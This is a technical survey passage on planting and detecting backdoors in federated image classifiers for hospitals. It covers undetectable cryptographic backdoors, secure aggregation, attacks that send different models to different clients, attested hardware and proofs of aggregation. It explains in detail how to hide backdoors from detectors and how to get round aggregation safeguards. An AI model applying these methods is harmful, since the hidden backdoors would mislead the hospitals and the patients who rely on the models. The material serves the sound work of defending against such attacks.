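The company would mainly keep the trigger from SAB. Both triggers in *DABS* were visible and looked the same in every image, so it is unclear whether the company could use that paper's method with SAB's trigger, which differs from photograph to photograph. The *DABS* subnetwork, with one channel per layer, may be too simple to recognise it. The company could instead fine-tune the whole model on marked images. If the result of Zhu and colleagues carries over from text to images, using photographs that resemble the hospitals' own would help preserve main-task accuracy, and the company might be able to get these through reconstruction.

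Clients still limit what the company can do while they receive each global model and continue to train it. The company may have to renew the backdoor during that time, as the server in *DABS* does every ten rounds.

Each renewal of the backdoor leaves evidence that a hospital can look for if it takes part in every round and compares successive global models. Sun, Li and colleagues are more pessimistic and think clients have too little information to defend themselves. The server in *DABS* waits until the model has converged. Ordinary training then changes the model only slightly, so overwriting a channel in every layer and setting its connections to exactly zero would stand out. The hospital might still be unable to tell whether the company or another client was responsible. Planting the backdoor by fine-tuning instead would spread the change over many more parameters and make it harder to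 recognise. In theory, a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find.

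## An untrusted trainer: backdoors that the customer cannot detect

The proofs about undetectable backdoors concern a dishonest trainer with direct access to the customer's data, not federated learning. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this attacker. The customer chooses the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed accuracy on labelled examples withheld from the trainer. The trainer can alter the training data, the labels and the training settings, or write the parameters by hand. It cannot add a separate network to detect the trigger, because the customer would notice the extra layers.

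Gu and colleagues tested this on 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign, and the backdoor made the model classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs | Marked stop signs classified as speed limits |
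|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

A customer who looked only at average accuracy would probably accept the networks with the square and the flower, but one who checked each class might not, because accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 3.6 to 12 points. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence, though this was a test of only one sign.

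In another test, a customer retrained a backdoored network on clean photographs of Swedish signs, replacing the last three layers and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The new network classified 74.9 per cent of ordinary signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7 per cent for one built from a network without a backdoor. On marked signs, it was correct only 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for the other network, so the backdoor had partly survived. Clients in federated learning normally train every layer, which should weaken the backdoor more.

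### What "undetectable" means

A customer can run a backdoor detector as well as measure accuracy, but later attacks have evaded many of the detectors researchers have built. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether any practical test could always detect a backdoor. They compared an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that returns both a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model gives a different answer.

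Let A be a test that outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

|Pr[A(honest model) = 1] − Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1]|

is negligible. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the security parameter, which sets the length of the key, increases.

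The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that use only the model's answers to submitted inputs, and white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that use every parameter. A clinic that sends photographs to an online classifier has black-box access, while the hospitals that trained the model have white-box access.

### A signature check inside the classifier

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. The trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the finished classifier. It treats each input as three parts: a single bit y for the desired answer, a block of bits σ that may hold a signature, and the rest of the input, w. The new model gives

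- the answer y, if σ is a valid signature of w and y together
- the original classifier's answer in all other cases

To use the backdoor, the attacker chooses y, signs w and y with the private key, and writes the signature into σ. In a photograph, the attacker could hide the signature in the lowest bits of the colour values, which would be a form of steganography. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and a 2,048-bit signature and the answer bit would change at most 2,049 of them, each by one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The signature depends on the rest of the picture, so it would not work if copied to another photograph. Resizing or recompressing the file would probably destroy it, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less fragile.

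The signature backdoor works with any classifier and needs no training data. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The original and backdoored models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester who found such an input would have forged a signature. Seeing other people's marked inputs doesn't help a tester make a new one, whereas anyone who sees a BadNets sticker can copy it.

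Someone who can read the model may still recognise the signature check, even if they can't activate it. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version for image classification that worked but required a lot of extra computation and depends on the user having only black-box access.

Further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor. In common designs, the signature check ends in a unit that outputs exactly zero when the signature is invalid, as it is on an ordinary image. The output stays at zero even if the check's parameters change slightly, so the gradient for those parameters is zero and gradient descent does not change them.

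Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general result. A trainer can run three copies of any network and output the majority answer, which is always the same as the original network's. Changing one parameter affects only one copy, so the majority never changes and every gradient is zero, whatever error measure the customer uses. The combined network therefore can't learn. A company could deliver such a model at the end of a project, but if it sent one out for training, the hospitals would soon notice that the model wasn't improving.

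### Changing only the random numbers

The white-box constructions apply to much narrower classes of model. One uses random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the output weights. The classifier is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, then learns the weights wᵢ from the data. An honest trainer draws the entries of each gᵢ from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key vector k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a half-integer, such as 1.5 or −0.5.

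Adding k to an input then shifts the angle in every cosine by half a turn, give or take whole turns that have no effect, so every cosine changes sign. Suppose a model has two cosine features with values 0.81 and −0.31 and weights 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.46, so the model predicts the positive class. After the attacker adds k, the features become −0.81 and 0.31, the sum becomes −0.46, and the model predicts the negative class.

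To detect this, a tester would have to distinguish the dishonest vectors from normal ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is infeasible if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. This construction is secure if sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting that data vary slightly more along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

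The trainer in the Fourier construction follows the prescribed algorithm on the customer's data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer who trusted those numbers would miss the backdoor even after verifying every calculation in the training.

However, the key only reverses a two-class decision, and anyone who sees an image before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further gradient descent.

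Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack with two standard Python libraries and found no detectable difference between backdoored and clean models. By default, they drew the vectors from an approximation of the distribution in the proof. Their tests are evidence that the attack is practical but can't confirm the assumption that no efficient test exists.

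### How much power does the key give?

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key to the Fourier construction can efficiently outperform the attacker who planted the backdoor. The key therefore gives the trainer no special power, although the customer still has a model that is easy to fool. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs far smaller changes to inputs than naturally occurring adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an honestly trained model. The criticism does not affect the proof of undetectability or the signature construction.

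Bogdanov and colleagues measure a backdoor's strength by how much better the key holder can do than any efficient attacker without the key. They then construct a stronger backdoor for deep networks that meet three constraints:

1. The first layer is a random matrix with normally distributed entries. It compresses the input and stays frozen during training.
2. The remaining layers, taken together, do not stretch or shrink distances too much.
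3. The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, like pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trainer chooses a random key z, with a +1 or −1 for each input value, and draws the first layer so that it maps z almost to zero. The first layer then gives nearly the same output for an image x and the altered image x + z, and the second constraint keeps the final outputs close.

For example, suppose one row of the first layer is (0.73, −1.21, 0.48) and the key is (1, 1, 1). An image with pixel values 120, 80 and 200 gives 86.80. Adding the key changes the pixels to 121, 81 and 201, and the result is still 86.80. Changing the original pixels to 121, 79 and 201 instead gives 89.22.

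The theorem covers every efficient training procedure that produces networks of this kind. Each has an efficient backdoored version that also returns a key. If the first layer compresses p input values into q numbers, no test can tell the two versions apart with an advantage much above √(q/p), even if the tester has unlimited computing power and sees every parameter. This part needs no cryptographic assumption. The second part assumes that lattice problems are hard, and puts the backdoor's strength at roughly

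2^(p/q) / (β√(pq))

or more, where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. Both expressions leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

The two versions therefore still differ, even though the backdoor is called "statistically undetectable". A simple test that sums the squares of the first layer's entries can tell them apart with an advantage of about √(q/p), because the backdoor makes the sum slightly smaller. This advantage is small only if the first layer compresses the input heavily.

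Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. For those sizes, √(q/p) is 0.57, and the strength formula gives less than 0.02 even if β is 1. This estimate is rough because it leaves out the constants, but the theorem probably guarantees very little for a network this small.

In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key gave outputs 200 to 400 million times closer to zero than the best solution that three other algorithms found. But the keys in those tests were stronger than the theorem allows, and Bogdanov and colleagues accept that this may make the backdoor statistically detectable. They think efficient tests could still be unable to detect it.

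This backdoor makes different inputs produce almost the same output but, unlike SAB's, cannot push an input into a chosen class. If a classifier labels a lesion malignant, adding the key does not change the label. The demonstration used a network that outputs a list of numbers describing each picture, rather than a classifier, because a final layer with only ten outputs would probably have broken the second constraint.

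### Ordinary image classifiers

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to SAB's goal. The attacker starts with a trained classifier and can make it assign any image to a chosen class. The attacker picks a few internal features at random and computes a faint pattern that strengthens them when added to an image. The attacker then alters some weights in the final layers so that those features favour the chosen class, and hides the alterations under random noise. The pattern changes each colour value by at most 24 on a scale from 0 to 255.

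Their proof compares the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original with only the noise added. Telling the two apart is as hard as sparse PCA. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy is harmless because it makes almost exactly the same predictions as the original, so a sound detector must accept it. This guarantee is weaker than being indistinguishable from an honestly trained model, because a customer might be able to tell that someone had added noise, but not whether the noise concealed a backdoor.

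The CIFAR-10 results, in percentages, suggest another problem.

| Network | Accuracy of the noisy copy | Accuracy with the backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 80.0 | 74.1 | 99.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 |
| Vision transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 |

The backdoor lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 8.5 points, while the noise alone did not lower it. A customer who knew what accuracy to expect could often distinguish the backdoored model from the one with only noise by using an ordinary accuracy test, which is the kind of efficient test the theorem is meant to rule out. The theorem holds as the layers become very wide, and this network is apparently not wide enough. The vision transformer's results fit the theory much better.

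Choudhary and colleagues trained the models further on 1 per cent of the training data for 20 passes, with mixed effects. On traffic signs, the attack success rate against ResNet-18 fell from 60.8 to 21.9 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the rate stayed above 99 per cent against both the small convolutional network and the transformer.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends cryptographic backdoors to trained image classifiers. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the evidence that these backdoors resist later defences as empirical. Earlier work used indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs, to achieve white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this technique remains far from practical, and even the honest models would have to contain scrambled programs.

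### What carries over to federated learning

The outsourcing company chooses the initial global model and delivers the final one, so it can plant a backdoor at either point. Unlike the trainers in these papers, it has no access to the hospitals' photographs, and the hospitals see and train every model in between. None of the proofs covers this arrangement, so the last two columns of the table are inferences from how each backdoor works.

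| Backdoor | Models the proof covers | When the company could plant it | Data the company would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any classifier, for customers with black-box access | At the start or on delivery | None |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer of frozen random features | At the start | None, if the hospitals train the output weights |
| Nearly equal outputs | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | At the start | None, if the hospitals train the later layers |
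| Altered weights under noise | Trained classifiers with fully connected final layers, compared with a noisy copy | On delivery | Images similar to the hospitals' |

The attacker's lack of data matters less when the backdoor is in the random first layer, because the attacker finishes tampering before training begins. Goldwasser and colleagues allow any efficient method of training the output weights, and Bogdanov and colleagues allow any efficient training of the later layers that respects their constraints. Federated averaging among honest hospitals should therefore qualify.

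Seeing the intermediate models should not help the hospitals either. Anyone with the first layer and the training data could simulate the rest of the training and produce such models. A test that used the intermediate models to expose the backdoor would therefore also work with simulated ones. The proofs rule out such a test, apart from the small advantage in the theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues. This argument assumes that the company behaves honestly after choosing the first layer.

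The first layer also has to stay frozen, because with random Fourier features, a change of half a unit in gᵢ·k is enough to stop the key from reversing that feature. In a ResNet like SAB's, clients normally train all the layers. A company that writes the training program could freeze the first layer, but the hospitals could see this and ask why.

They could also take the choice of random numbers away from the company. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this: the customer supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that it drew them correctly, or several parties generate them together. Ten hospitals could use the third method without much effort. Each would choose a secret number and send the others a commitment, a sealed version that it cannot change. Once everyone had committed, they would reveal the numbers and combine them into a seed for a standard random number generator.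 Each hospital could then generate the initial model itself and compare it with the company's. If at least one hospital chose its number honestly and all of them revealed theirs, nobody could control the result. This works only if training starts from random parameters, because the hospitals cannot regenerate a pre-trained model from a seed.

A signature check in the initial model might survive the averaging. If its gradients are zero for every honest hospital, neither their updates nor the averaging will change it. Weight decay, a common training setting that pulls all parameters towards zero, would gradually alter it, as would noise added by the server. But the hospitals can read the model and might recognise the extra component, so the black-box proof offers the company little protection from them. The proof applies much better to a clinic that uses the model through an online service.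 A company that runs such a service could also return false answers without a backdoor, though a backdoor would let it sell the key to others.

If the company alters the weights just before delivery, the hospitals can compare successive global models, as they could with the server in *DABS*. The definition of undetectability doesn't cover this comparison, because it gives the tester only one finished model. The proof by Choudhary and colleagues lets the tester know the original weights, but the tester's task is only to distinguish a backdoor from noise. If the company was already adding noise for differential privacy, it would have an innocent explanation for an unusually large change. However, no proof covers noise that a server adds round after round. A company that had to prove it had averaged correctly also could not make such a change unnoticed.

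A client has neither opportunity, since it does not choose the initial model or deliver the final one. No theorem covers the client that Xu and colleagues study. Their evidence that SAB is hard to detect comes from experiments with particular tests. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through poisoned data are generally detectable, because existing methods can find traces of them in how a model represents its training images. Those methods may be hard to use against a dishonest hospital, because it does not share its marked images.

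Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defence that does not depend on detecting the backdoor. The user runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs, so that a small change to the input has little effect on the result. A hospital could do this with every photograph, whoever had planted the backdoor. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, but too much noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change. The proof that the model stays accurate also applies only if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. Xu and colleagues did not test SAB against this defence.

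## Limits on the company: secure aggregation, attested hardware and proofs of aggregation

Hospitals that do not fully trust the company can limit what it does with their updates. With secure aggregation, the company sees only the sum of the updates. Attested hardware lets the hospitals check which program the company runs, and a proof of aggregation lets them check that it followed the agreed rule. Secure aggregation also makes a malicious client harder to catch, because the company cannot inspect each client's update.

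### Secure aggregation

In SecAgg, a protocol from 2017, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number called a mask. One client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds up all the updates.

The three hospitals in the first worked round had updates of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.4. Suppose they write these in tenths, as 3, −1 and 4, and calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. Hospitals 1 and 2 share the mask 57, hospitals 1 and 3 share 21, and hospitals 2 and 3 share 88. In the formula in *DisAgg* (2026), the lower-numbered client of each pair subtracts the mask and the other adds it.

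| Hospital | Update in tenths | Masks | What the company receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −57 − 21 | 25 |
| 2 | −1 | +57 − 88 | 68 |
| 3 | 4 | +21 + 88 | 13 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 106, which is 6 modulo 100 |

The company gets the correct sum, +0.6, and can move the global value from 2.0 to 2.2 as before. It learns nothing about hospital 1's update from the 25 it receives, because any update could have produced that number with the right masks. In a real system, each pair of hospitals shares a short key and uses it to generate a mask for every parameter. The hospitals must verify whose key they are receiving, or the company could pose as hospital 2 and learn a mask.

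If hospital 3 loses its connection before sending anything, its masks do not cancel, and the other two masked updates add up to 93. To prepare for this, each client in SecAgg gives the others pieces of its keys in advance. With enough pieces, the company can rebuild the missing masks and calculate 93 + 21 + 88 = 202, which is 2 modulo 100, the correct sum of 3 and −1. But if hospital 3 was only slow and its 13 arrives later, the company could remove the same masks and read hospital 3's update. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client therefore also adds a private mask. The other clients help the company remove either a client's shared masks or its private one, but not both.

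Secure aggregation stops the company from reconstructing photographs from one hospital's update. The protection is weaker in a small group. If the company ran one of the three clients, it could subtract its own update from the total and learn the sum of the other two.

The same secrecy also protects a malicious client. If hospital 3 sends +3.1 instead of +0.4, the company receives 40 from it instead of 13, and both numbers look random. The sum rises to +3.3, which may look suspicious, but the company cannot tell which hospital caused it. Filters such as Krum and FLAME no longer work because they compare individual updates. *SAFELearning* (2021) adds that the server may have no test data with which to detect such an attack.

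Some systems make each client prove that its hidden update stays within a length limit. *PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL as examples. As with norm bounding, an attacker who takes part in every round can still work within the limit.

The company can still alter the global model under secure aggregation. It adds the sum of the clients' updates to G(t) and can insert a subnetwork, as in *DABS*, before sending out the result.

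### Different models for different clients

A dishonest server can also get around the secrecy. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes attacks in which the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. In the first attack, the target receives the real model, and everyone else receives one that always produces an update of zero. If hospital 1 is the target, the company receives masked versions of 3, 0 and 0, which add up to 3, hospital 1's update.

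One way to suppress updates is to give all the neurons in a layer biases so low that they never activate. The gradients for that layer and every earlier one are then zero. A hospital could easily notice this, because the model would give the same answer for every photograph and training would hardly change it.

The second attack is harder to notice because the server suppresses the other clients' gradients for only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions. The server alters the target's model so that those parameters have a non-zero gradient only if the training batch has a property the server has chosen. It can then tell from the sum whether, for example, the target trained on a particular photograph.

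Both attacks work with any number of clients and against a perfect secure aggregation protocol. Such protocols assume that nobody can tamper with an honest client's input. In federated learning, that input is an update, which depends on the model the server sent.

Neither attack plants a backdoor itself, but the first gives the company access to individual updates again. The company could try to reconstruct data from those updates and use it to help fine-tune a backdoor into the model. It could also use inconsistent models more directly, by delivering a backdoored final model to one hospital and a clean one to the rest.

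### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor and its memory. If the hardware works as intended, even the machine's administrator cannot see or change what happens inside. The company could then own the server without being able to interfere with the aggregation.

The hospitals also need to know which program is running in the TEE. They can check this through attestation. As the software loads, the processor calculates hashes, or short fingerprints, of the firmware, operating system and program. It signs them with a key that is unique to the chip and that the manufacturer vouches for. A hospital checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved. Changing a single line of the program would change its hash.

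*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's system for phones. Each phone encrypts its data before uploading it, and a program called the ledger, which runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), holds the decryption keys. An access policy attached to the data lists the programs that may process it and how often. The ledger releases keys only to those programs, and only when they run in TEEs.

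Before uploading anything, a phone checks that:

1. the attestation comes from genuine hardware, and the hashes of the firmware, operating system and ledger are ones it accepts
2. the ledger itself created the encryption key
3. the access policy is acceptable
4. a public log contains the approvals of the ledger and the policy

Google publishes the source code of the ledger and the processing programs, with build instructions, so that anyone can check the hashes. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log, called Rekor, and anyone can detect changes to past entries. Outsiders can therefore find every ledger program and policy that a phone might accept. Phones could also require an auditor's signature, though Google's production system did not use this option in March 2025. Hospitals could act as their own auditors, but someone would have to read the code, because attestation shows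 only which program is running, not whether it is safe.

*Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Gboard used the system to find words missing from its dictionaries, including 3,600 in Indonesian in two days. The differential privacy guarantee was ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, per phone per week. Google later used similar hardware to study AI features in its Pixel Recorder app. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a language model inside the TEE answers questions about users' interactions, and only aggregated answers leave the TEE. Both projects collect statistics, but in March 2025 Van Overveldt and Ramage expected to use the method to train Gboard's models soon.

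In the hospital example, a company that aggregated updates in a TEE could not secretly change the aggregation rule. But Google designed its checks to protect privacy, and preventing backdoors would require more. Eichner and colleagues allow the initial weights to remain secret because they do not affect the privacy guarantee. This would be a serious gap for the hospitals, because the company could start from a model that already contained a backdoor. The company could also alter the finished model after it left the TEE. To prevent this, the program in the TEE would have to sign the model, and the hospitals would have to check the signature.

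Attested hardware handles a malicious client better than secure aggregation does, because the program in the TEE can read individual updates and clip or filter them without showing them to the company. A newer Google design, described by Gascón and Raykova (2026) in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, combines a TEE with secure aggregation so that individual contributions remain encrypted even inside the hardware. This protects the data if the TEE fails, but it gives up the advantage against malicious clients, because the program cannot compare updates it never sees. Neither design proves that clients trained honestly, and Eichner and colleagues note that TEEs are not widely available on phones.

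### Attacks on the hardware

Eichner and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their threat model because such attacks require "a very high degree of sophistication" and have no known remedy. This exclusion became harder to justify in October 2025, when researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and its slot and compromise the operating system's kernel. The attack is cheap and takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

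TEE.fail works against Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, including the AMD technology in Google's system. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they could extract attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. With such a key, a company could run any program and still sign the hashes of the approved one. The hospitals' checks would then succeed even if the aggregation was dishonest.

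Physical access is a much bigger problem with the company than with an outside hacker, because the company may own the server. The hospitals could insist that the hardware stay in another firm's data centre, so that the company would need that firm's help or a way to break in. Some attacks do not require opening the machine. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from traces such as timing or patterns of memory access. Gascón and Raykova mention two recent ones, SNPeek and TDXray, and expect researchers to find more.

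### Proofs of aggregation

A server can also prove that it followed the agreed rule without special hardware. Each client first seals its update in a published commitment. A common type is the Pedersen commitment:

C = w·G + r·H

Here w is the value, r is a random number that hides it, and G and H are fixed public points on an elliptic curve. Nobody can feasibly find another pair of numbers that gives the same C.

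These commitments can be added together. Suppose the three hospitals commit to 3, −1 and 4 with the random numbers 12, 35 and 20. Then

C₁ + C₂ + C₃ = (3 − 1 + 4)·G + (12 + 35 + 20)·H = 6·G + 67·H

The company announces 6 and 67, and every hospital can check that they match the published commitments. To announce 7 instead of 6, the company would have to find a different random number that led to the same point, which is infeasible.

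*zkFL* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The server proves that the commitments match the updates it received, that it added the updates correctly and that each client signed its own commitment. The server therefore cannot drop, replace or invent an update. For ResNet50, with 23.5 million parameters, creating a proof took about 55 minutes and checking it took about half as long. Over 50 rounds, the two steps add up to almost three days, not counting the time clients need to create their commitments.

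A proof of the sum also rules out filtering, because the server has to include every update. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, extend the proof to a rule that excludes outliers. Each client scales its update to a standard length before sending it and commits separately to the original length. The server checks the scaled lengths, adds the updates up and compares each one with the total, w̄, using cosine similarity:

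cos(w̄, wᵢ) = (w̄·wᵢ) / (‖w̄‖ ‖wᵢ‖)

The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The server keeps updates whose similarity reaches a public threshold and averages them at their original lengths. It proves each step without revealing whose updates it excluded. Lesaignoux and colleagues avoided Krum and the median because proving the sorting and comparisons in those rules takes a lot of computation.

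The table compares how long the two systems take per round. The zkFL times were measured with up to 32 clients, while the filtering system's times are estimates.

| System | What the server proves | Parameters | Clients | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Sum | 23.5 million | Up to 32 | 55 minutes | About 27 minutes |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Filtering and average | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
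| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Filtering and average | 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

The estimated checking time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and would be about 16 minutes for a ResNet-18 (11.2 million parameters) with 100 clients. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider such delays acceptable in medical imaging, where collecting the data takes much longer. The hospitals could also keep training while they waited for the proofs, as long as they checked them all before using the model.

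### What a correct proof leaves open

A proof of the sum does not protect against a malicious client, because it only shows that the company included the client's update correctly. The company could also run its own client and submit a malicious update through it, but it would then have only a client's powers.

The filtering system is designed to stop malicious clients, but there is little evidence that it would stop a backdoor. In tests with 10 to 40 per cent malicious clients, accuracy was on average 2.7 points lower than with ordinary averaging and no attack, but none of the six attacks tested was a backdoor. Cosine similarity also ignores an update's length, so multiplying the update by 100 doesn't change its score. The rule restores the original lengths before averaging, so a client whose update pointed in an acceptable direction could still scale it up. The system would need a separate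 length limit to prevent this.

The server in this system sees every update in full, so it could still try to reconstruct the hospitals' photographs. *PRoVeFL* uses several servers, which filter encrypted updates together. As long as at least one server is honest, the updates stay private and the clients can verify the result. The hospitals could run one of the servers themselves.

Pasquini and colleagues point out that a proof of the sum is of little use if the company alone applies the sum to the model, so clients must calculate the new parameters themselves. Alternatively, clients can compare the model they receive with a verified record. In *zkFL-Health* (2025), a design for medical AI, the server records a hash of each new model on a blockchain together with the proof, and clients check their copy against the hash.

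A proof of aggregation also does not cover the initial model, which could already contain a backdoor unless the hospitals generate it together.

A small group can check a plain sum without zero-knowledge proofs. If the hospitals already use pairwise masks, each can sign its masked update and send it to the other hospitals as well as the company. Everyone can then add up the masked updates and check the new global model against the result, without learning more than the sum. For a ResNet-18 at four bytes per parameter, each hospital would send about 45 megabytes to each recipient per round.

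### What the hospitals could check today

Without any of these systems, the hospitals can still compare the models they receive. In each round, every hospital hashes the file from the company before training and sends the hash to the others. They need a channel that the company does not control, such as their own email or a phone call. If two honest hospitals received different models, their hashes will differ. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends checking that all clients have the same model as a defence against the attack by Pasquini and colleagues. Comparing hashes is easy for ten hospitals, but phones that cannot contact each other directly would need something like a public log.

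Matching hashes do not show that the model is correct, because the company could send the same backdoored model to everyone. To check the averaging, the hospitals could send their signed updates to an auditor, who would recalculate the average and compare it with the change in the global model. The calculation takes little time. Small rounding differences are normal. If the company adds random noise, it would have to disclose how it generated the noise. The main drawback is that the auditor could try to reconstruct photographs from the updates, just as the company could.

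Checking only some rounds would expose less data. Suppose the company alters the model in 5 of 50 rounds, as it would if it renewed a backdoor every ten rounds. If the auditor checks 10 rounds at random, the chance of including at least one of the altered rounds is

1 − C(45, 10)/C(50, 10) ≈ 69 per cent

With 20 rounds, the chance rises to 93 per cent. The company must not know in advance which rounds the auditor will choose. The auditor should always include the last round, since a company that alters the model only once would probably do it then. The hospitals should also compare the hash of the model they install with that of the last model the auditor checked.

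Each hospital can test incoming models on its own photographs and look for unusual changes between rounds. It should keep every global model for later investigation. Storing 50 rounds of a ResNet-18 takes only about 2.2 gigabytes. An auditor who sees individual updates can look for unusually long ones. But if a malicious hospital's update looks ordinary, the auditor will include it in the average and confirm that the company's result is correct.
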